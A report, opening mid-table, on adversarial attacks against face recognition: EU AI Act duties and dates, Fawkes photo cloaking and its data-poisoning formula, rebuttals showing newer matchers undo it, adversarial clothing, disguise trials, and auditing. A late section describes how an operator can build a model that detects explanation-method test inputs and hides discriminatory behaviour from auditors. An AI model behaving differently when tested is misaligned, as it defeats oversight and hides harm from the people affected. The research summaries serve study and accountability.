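| Comparing stadium camera footage with a database after an incident | Checking people against a list of banned spectators as they step up to the stadium entrance |
| Identifying a suspected burglar from a private security camera | Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank |
| Finding a fugitive through a reverse image search | Letting staff into secure areas, including power facilities and ports |
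| Sorting people by ethnic origin from their faces | Estimating age to keep children off a service |

Article 15 does not cover face recognition on phones, at banks or on locked doors, which are the systems a thief would attack by impersonating someone. It mostly covers searches of footage, where dodging is the more likely attack, so it does address one weakness. It also does not cover age checks, which children have passed with drawn-on stubble.

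The Commission has also drafted guidelines, dated 19 May 2026, on which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### Dates, and who must prove what

Article 15 does not yet apply to face recognition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

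The missing standards affect who assesses a biometric system. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets a provider assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. If no such standards or official substitutes exist, the provider must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, a public regulator, acts as the notified body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and replacing the system's matcher could count as one.

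*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, contains two further provisions that limit what providers must prove. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Its provider may then satisfy the clause on adversarial examples through general product security rules.

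| System | Who must prove compliance with Article 15 | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| New remote identification system | Provider | Notified body or public regulator, or the provider's own assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authority's existing remote system | Provider and the authority using it | Depends on the system, as above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
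| Private operator's existing remote system, design unchanged | Nobody | | |
| Phone unlocking, bank login, one-to-one gate | Nobody | | |

For the last row, the buyer can still require a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 or CEN/TS 18099 by contract. EU and UK data protection law also requires organisations to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. That duty covers face verification, but the law doesn't prescribe a test for adversarial patterns.

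The amending law also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. That could remove one obstacle to testing whether an attack works better on some groups than on others, although Article 15 does not require this comparison.

In the United States, NIST maintains a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, a term that includes impersonation here but not in NIST's face tests. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary but imposes no requirements. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, which federal agencies use to check people's identities online, do call for protection against both presentation and injection attacks.

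## Who uses adversarial examples, and what that means for accountability

Standards for biometric systems treat anyone who tries to fool one as an attacker. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object that some attackers are protesters, journalists or researchers, and that these people are worse off when a system becomes harder to fool.

### When the attacker is a protester

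The paper draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that a technology's design can favour some political arrangements and rule out others. Usually police forces, employers or landlords decide whether to install face recognition, and the people in front of the cameras seldom have a say. When the paper came out, Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the web to identify people, let people opt out only if they sent it an image of their government ID.

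For someone in that position, an attack may be the only way to refuse. A photographer at a protest could alter the pictures before posting them so that software does not pick out the protesters. A matcher that resists altered pictures removes this option, and it cannot tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Albert and colleagues imagine how the contest might go:

1. Protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces.
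2. Protesters put on clothes with computed patterns, and the state installs a published toolkit that resists them.
3. Protesters switch to printed glasses like those of Sharif and colleagues, and the state identifies them by their irises or their walk instead.

In this scenario, the researchers who developed each defence may only have wanted more reliable software, but the result is more intrusive surveillance. The second step is the weakest, because a state may not need a special defence. The newer transformer matchers recognised people through computed face paint more than 90% of the time, although nobody had trained them to resist it. Withholding defences would therefore do less to protect protest than the scenario suggests.

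The argument also applies to outside investigations. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tests whether a model was trained on a particular photograph. Someone who discovers this way that a company used a photograph of their face may have grounds to sue, and a defence against the attack would leave them without that evidence.

Albert and colleagues want vendors to turn away governments with poor human rights records and to refuse to harden systems against protesters. They also propose building systems to log how clients use them and what attacks they face. They based these proposals on efforts to restrain the spyware trade, but concede that voluntary rules did not stop abuses there. The logs could also backfire by identifying people who tried to evade the system.

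### The same tools in other hands

A pattern that hides a protester from face recognition would also hide a fugitive. Someone who thinks a check is lawful and well supervised will see defending against such patterns as ordinary maintenance. Albert and colleagues argue that an engineer who calls every evader an attacker has already taken the operator's side, but they do not claim that every evasion is justified.

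Neither side has much evidence that people use these tools, so the dispute is about what the tools would allow if they worked. Nobody has confirmed a crime that relied on a computed pattern to defeat face recognition, and the makers of protective patterns have not documented a protester who used one to escape a police search.

The political effect of defending face recognition against adversarial examples depends partly on whether the defence stops impersonation, dodging or both. Albert and colleagues do not distinguish between the two attacks. Impersonation harms the enrolled person whose identity the attacker borrows, and few people defend it. A vendor can protect that person without doing much against dodging, for example with a stricter match threshold or live enrolment photographs. Adversarial training makes both attacks harder.

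### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, offered people a way to protect themselves before any camera sees them. Their free tool alters photographs that a person is about to post, in case a company later collects them to build a recognition system. It works in three steps:

1. Pick a photograph x_T of somebody whose face is very different from the user's.
2. Find the small change δ to the user's photograph x that solves

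   min over δ of Dist( Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ) ), with |δ| < ρ,

   where Φ is a public face model that produces embeddings, Dist is the distance between two embeddings, and ρ is the perturbation budget.
3. Post the altered photograph under the user's own name.

A system built from such photographs links the user's name to the wrong part of the embedding space. An ordinary street camera picture of the user maps to a different part, so the system mistakes the user for someone else. This is data poisoning, because the user corrupts the system's training data rather than the later camera picture.

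Shan and colleagues reported protection above 95% in their main experiments. They also tested the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ with photographs of one co-author, using 50 for enrolment and 32 for testing. Alterations computed on an ordinary model protected all the test photographs on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. Alterations computed on an adversarially trained model protected all of them on all three services. But a test on one person does not show how well the alterations protect other people, and Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues later measured much weaker protection.

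Fawkes also depended on users altering nearly all their photographs. In one experiment, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photographs were unaltered. If someone has 50 photographs online and each has an independent 5% chance of being unaltered, perhaps because a friend or an employer posted it, the chance that all 50 are altered is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

### A posted photograph cannot be changed

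By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, then tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary matcher misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people.

The researchers then tested how the company that collects the photographs could respond. Since anyone can run the tools, they used them to alter public photographs of half the celebrities, then trained a matcher to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. The matcher misidentified protected users no more often than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that recognised altered photographs with 99.8% precision, and warned that police might take an interest in people whose pictures it flagged.

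A company that knows nothing about the tools can simply switch to another model.

| Tool | Released | Matchers it fooled | Matchers it did not fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, first version | July 2020 | The one it was designed against | All the others tested |
| Fawkes, updated | April 2021 | Its new target and several older ones | MagFace and a matcher built on CLIP |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard ones, including MagFace | The matcher built on CLIP |

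MagFace came out in March 2021, so the updated Fawkes was already out of date when it was released. The update also did little to protect earlier users. When half of a person's photographs had the old alteration and half had the new one, the matcher that the update targeted misidentified that person only 6% of the time.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain this with a game played in rounds. In each round the user posts altered photographs, and the company adds them to its collection. The company chooses its training method afterwards and can apply it to photographs from any earlier round. The user wins only if every past alteration survives every later method for as long as the face stays recognisable, which may be a decade or more. If a new model each year had a 30% chance of undoing an old alteration, the alteration would have about a 3% chance of lasting ten years. A company could also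 ignore photographs posted since the first such tools appeared and match new pictures against older ones.

Shan and colleagues had expected cloaking to keep pace with recognition, but updating the tool does not protect photographs that someone has already copied. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can help, and that the tools may leave some people worse off by persuading them to post pictures they would have kept private. Their experiments used curated photographs and only one protected user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. Other choices helped the user. The photographs were already cropped to a fixed size, so the alteration did not have to survive unknown preprocessing, and only the matcher's first guess counted, whereas police may look through 50 candidates.

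Newer tools still have this problem. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes refinements that raised average protection across six models from 76.6% to 86.6%, but all six models already existed at the time of testing. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) covers a related case, in which people alter photographs to stop others from training an image generator on their face. In its comparison, regenerating the photograph with a large image model removed most of the protection from every method.

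Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera normally has the advantage, because the operator has to commit to a defence first and the wearer can adapt to it. The wearer loses this advantage if anyone keeps the footage, because they can later run a newer matcher on it. The wearer is then in the same position as a Fawkes user.

### Patterned cars and clothes

noRecognition, a project by the security specialist Bill Swearingen, sells clothing with computed patterns. Swearingen presented it in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. An AI model generates a pattern, tests it on detection software, and adjusts the pattern if the software still recognises what it covers. After about 31 million tests, Swearingen said, the model could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*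 (2026).

No single pattern defeats all 11. Swearingen said in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he was still looking for one that works on many models at once. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the scores come from digital tests with simulated printing and full access to the detectors' weights. The best result against a detector extracted from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 attempts, or 61.7%.

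The one physical demonstration used a Toyota Yaris and a camera from Flock Safety, whose products photograph passing vehicles for American police forces. Donut Media, a YouTube channel that worked with Swearingen, filmed it, and Rivers (2026) describes the video in *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*. The camera was over 90% confident that the bare car was a vehicle. By Swearingen's account, it saves a picture only above 75%. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and failed to trigger only when they covered the windows too. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the project had released neither raw logs nor an independent audit.

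Even a perfect pattern of this kind might not prevent identification. It stops software from detecting a person or a car, but a face recognition system with its own face detector may still find the face above a patterned sweatshirt. In the T-shirt trials by Ibsen and colleagues, face detectors found the wearer's real face every time the person stood normally.

noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train on them, and it makes a different pattern for each buyer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had considered secret variation between users as a possible answer to companies that train against a known tool. They called its design an open problem and added that it would not help against a company that simply waits for better models.

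Other makers' claims have had little outside testing. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* covers the brands Cap_able, Urban Privacy and Vollebak, and repeats a warning from the website Digital Trends that a controlled test on one detector cannot prove a garment works in public. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, report that their printed garments reliably hid wearers from person detectors indoors and outdoors, but they tested their own design. Adam Harvey, who created the face-painting style CV Dazzle in 2010, now warns that those looks no longer work.

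Zenni makes glasses whose lenses reflect infrared light. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* (2026) summarises an independent test in which journalists at 404 Media could not unlock an iPhone with its face scan while wearing the glasses, but the wearer could still be identified from an ordinary daylight photograph. The lenses block infrared sensors and contain no adversarial pattern.

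*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) warns that people who rely on adversarial garments or similar tools to evade detection may face danger if researchers have not tested those tools properly. None of the physical attack studies it reviewed discussed consent procedures or formal approval for their human participants.

### Simple disguises against newer matchers

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises that professional designers had invented without any computation. From 120 ideas they built seven, and 39 volunteers wore them while walking towards a camera at a mock control gate. The team ran videos of the walks through open systems available in December 2022, and through newer ones in January 2024. The table shows the share of the 22 white volunteers whom the system identified. The first two columns of figures use whichever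 system did best on each disguise, and the last two use one 2024 system throughout.

| Disguise | Best system, 2022 | Best system, 2024 | One 2024 system, 39 people enrolled | Same system, about 3,000 enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat that lights the face | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

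A year of progress in face recognition undid much of the protection that snoods (tubes of fabric worn around the neck and face) had given, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues would have predicted. But this improvement in recognition depended on a very small gallery. With about 3,000 people enrolled, which is closer to a real watchlist, the same system again missed most people in snoods. An operator also cannot pick the best system for each disguise in advance, so the last two columns are more realistic.

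The best 2024 system identified 45% of white volunteers wearing the lit hat and 88% of Black volunteers wearing it, though only eight Black volunteers took part. A disguise may therefore protect some protesters but not others.

### Testing products from outside

Some designers see their work as a way to expose weak systems. Kate Rose, who makes fabric that confuses licence plate readers, argued in The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* that a system cloth can fool should perhaps not be used for important decisions. The artist Simon Weckert tried a patterned fabric at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin, and pointed out that nobody outside the government can check how its own cameras would react. The city keeps the manufacturer secret.

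Auditors who cannot see inside a product can still send it a picture, change one thing and see whether the answer changes. If a faint change to the picture changes the answer, the product depends on something that should not matter. Jaiswal and colleagues did this by applying stock filters to photographs and comparing the effect across groups of people.

An audit can also mislead. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial services on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in guessing gender. By October 2019, the accuracy gap between their best-served and worst-served groups on that task was at most half a percentage point, while at Clarifai, which those audits had not covered, it was 19.1 points. On guessing age, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points.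 The companies had probably fixed the task that auditors measured and little else. A vendor could respond to an adversarial audit the same way, by training its matcher on the published patterns and leaving it vulnerable to new ones.

Naming a company in an audit puts pressure on it, but can also end outside testing. After being named, IBM removed face recognition from its public service and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues note that business customers may still be using a product that auditors can no longer access.

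Auditors also need pictures of people's faces, but the celebrities in the test set had not agreed to take part, and collecting more pictures of under-represented groups exposes those groups to greater privacy risks. Petrelli and colleagues asked their volunteers for consent and kept the videos away from commercial services to protect them, so their results cover only open models. Protecting volunteers is therefore one reason evidence on real products is scarce. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit can justify stopping a deployment but can never justify approving one.

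Testers take a legal risk as well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and for years courts disagreed on whether breaking a website's terms of service counted. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination, a federal court held that breaking the terms of service alone was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A vendor can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. Researchers who create false profiles, as Kim and colleagues did on dating apps, face more legal risk than those who buy a camera and test it at home.

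### When the system recognises the auditor

An auditor may ask for an explanation of a decision instead of testing the product with altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest operator can fake one. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that explain a single decision by varying the input many times and recording which variations change the answer. Many of these variations look unlike any real case, so the operator can build a classifier e that treats them differently:

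e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) if it looks like a test.

A model can be built to hide discrimination from explanation methods. It decides real cases with one function, which may discriminate by race, and handles the artificial inputs that these methods generate with another, which relies on something harmless. The explanation is based mostly on the second function, so race appears to hardly matter. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on tables of crime and credit data, not on photographs, and nobody has shown a face recognition vendor doing it.

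Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' detector recognised altered photographs almost perfectly, and a vendor could easily adapt it to send suspected test pictures to a more careful model. Auditors can reduce this risk by using pictures that look like the product's ordinary traffic, so that crude filters can't pick them out, or by demanding access to the model itself.

### Who answers for a wrong match

The known court and regulatory cases over wrong face recognition matches involve ordinary errors, not adversarial examples. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a face search wrongly matched him to the suspect. A 2024 settlement of his lawsuit prohibits the city's police from arresting anyone based solely on a face recognition result. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years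 because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it.

The closest precedent on hidden weaknesses is the British case *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it never checked whether its face recognition software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court ruled that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

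In all three cases the operator was held responsible for the system, not the company that built it. By the same reasoning, a police force that knows its matcher is fragile could not excuse a wrong match by blaming the vendor's secrecy. No court appears to have tested this argument. Article 15 of the AI Act will put duties on vendors too, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

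Petrelli and colleagues recommend that a named person take responsibility for each identification. They cite a 2018 British police trial in which only 8 of 42 matches were correct. A reviewer can catch many such errors by comparing the two faces. Human review helps less against an impersonator at an unstaffed gate, where nobody looks at the picture until the victim complains. The victim then has to prove that the machine was wrong without having access to it.

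Because face recognition is known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, a guilty defendant can also claim that an attacker impersonated them. To judge this claim, a court would need the original camera image, the similarity score, the match threshold and the version of the matcher used that day. If the operator has kept none of these, neither side can show whether the match was sound.
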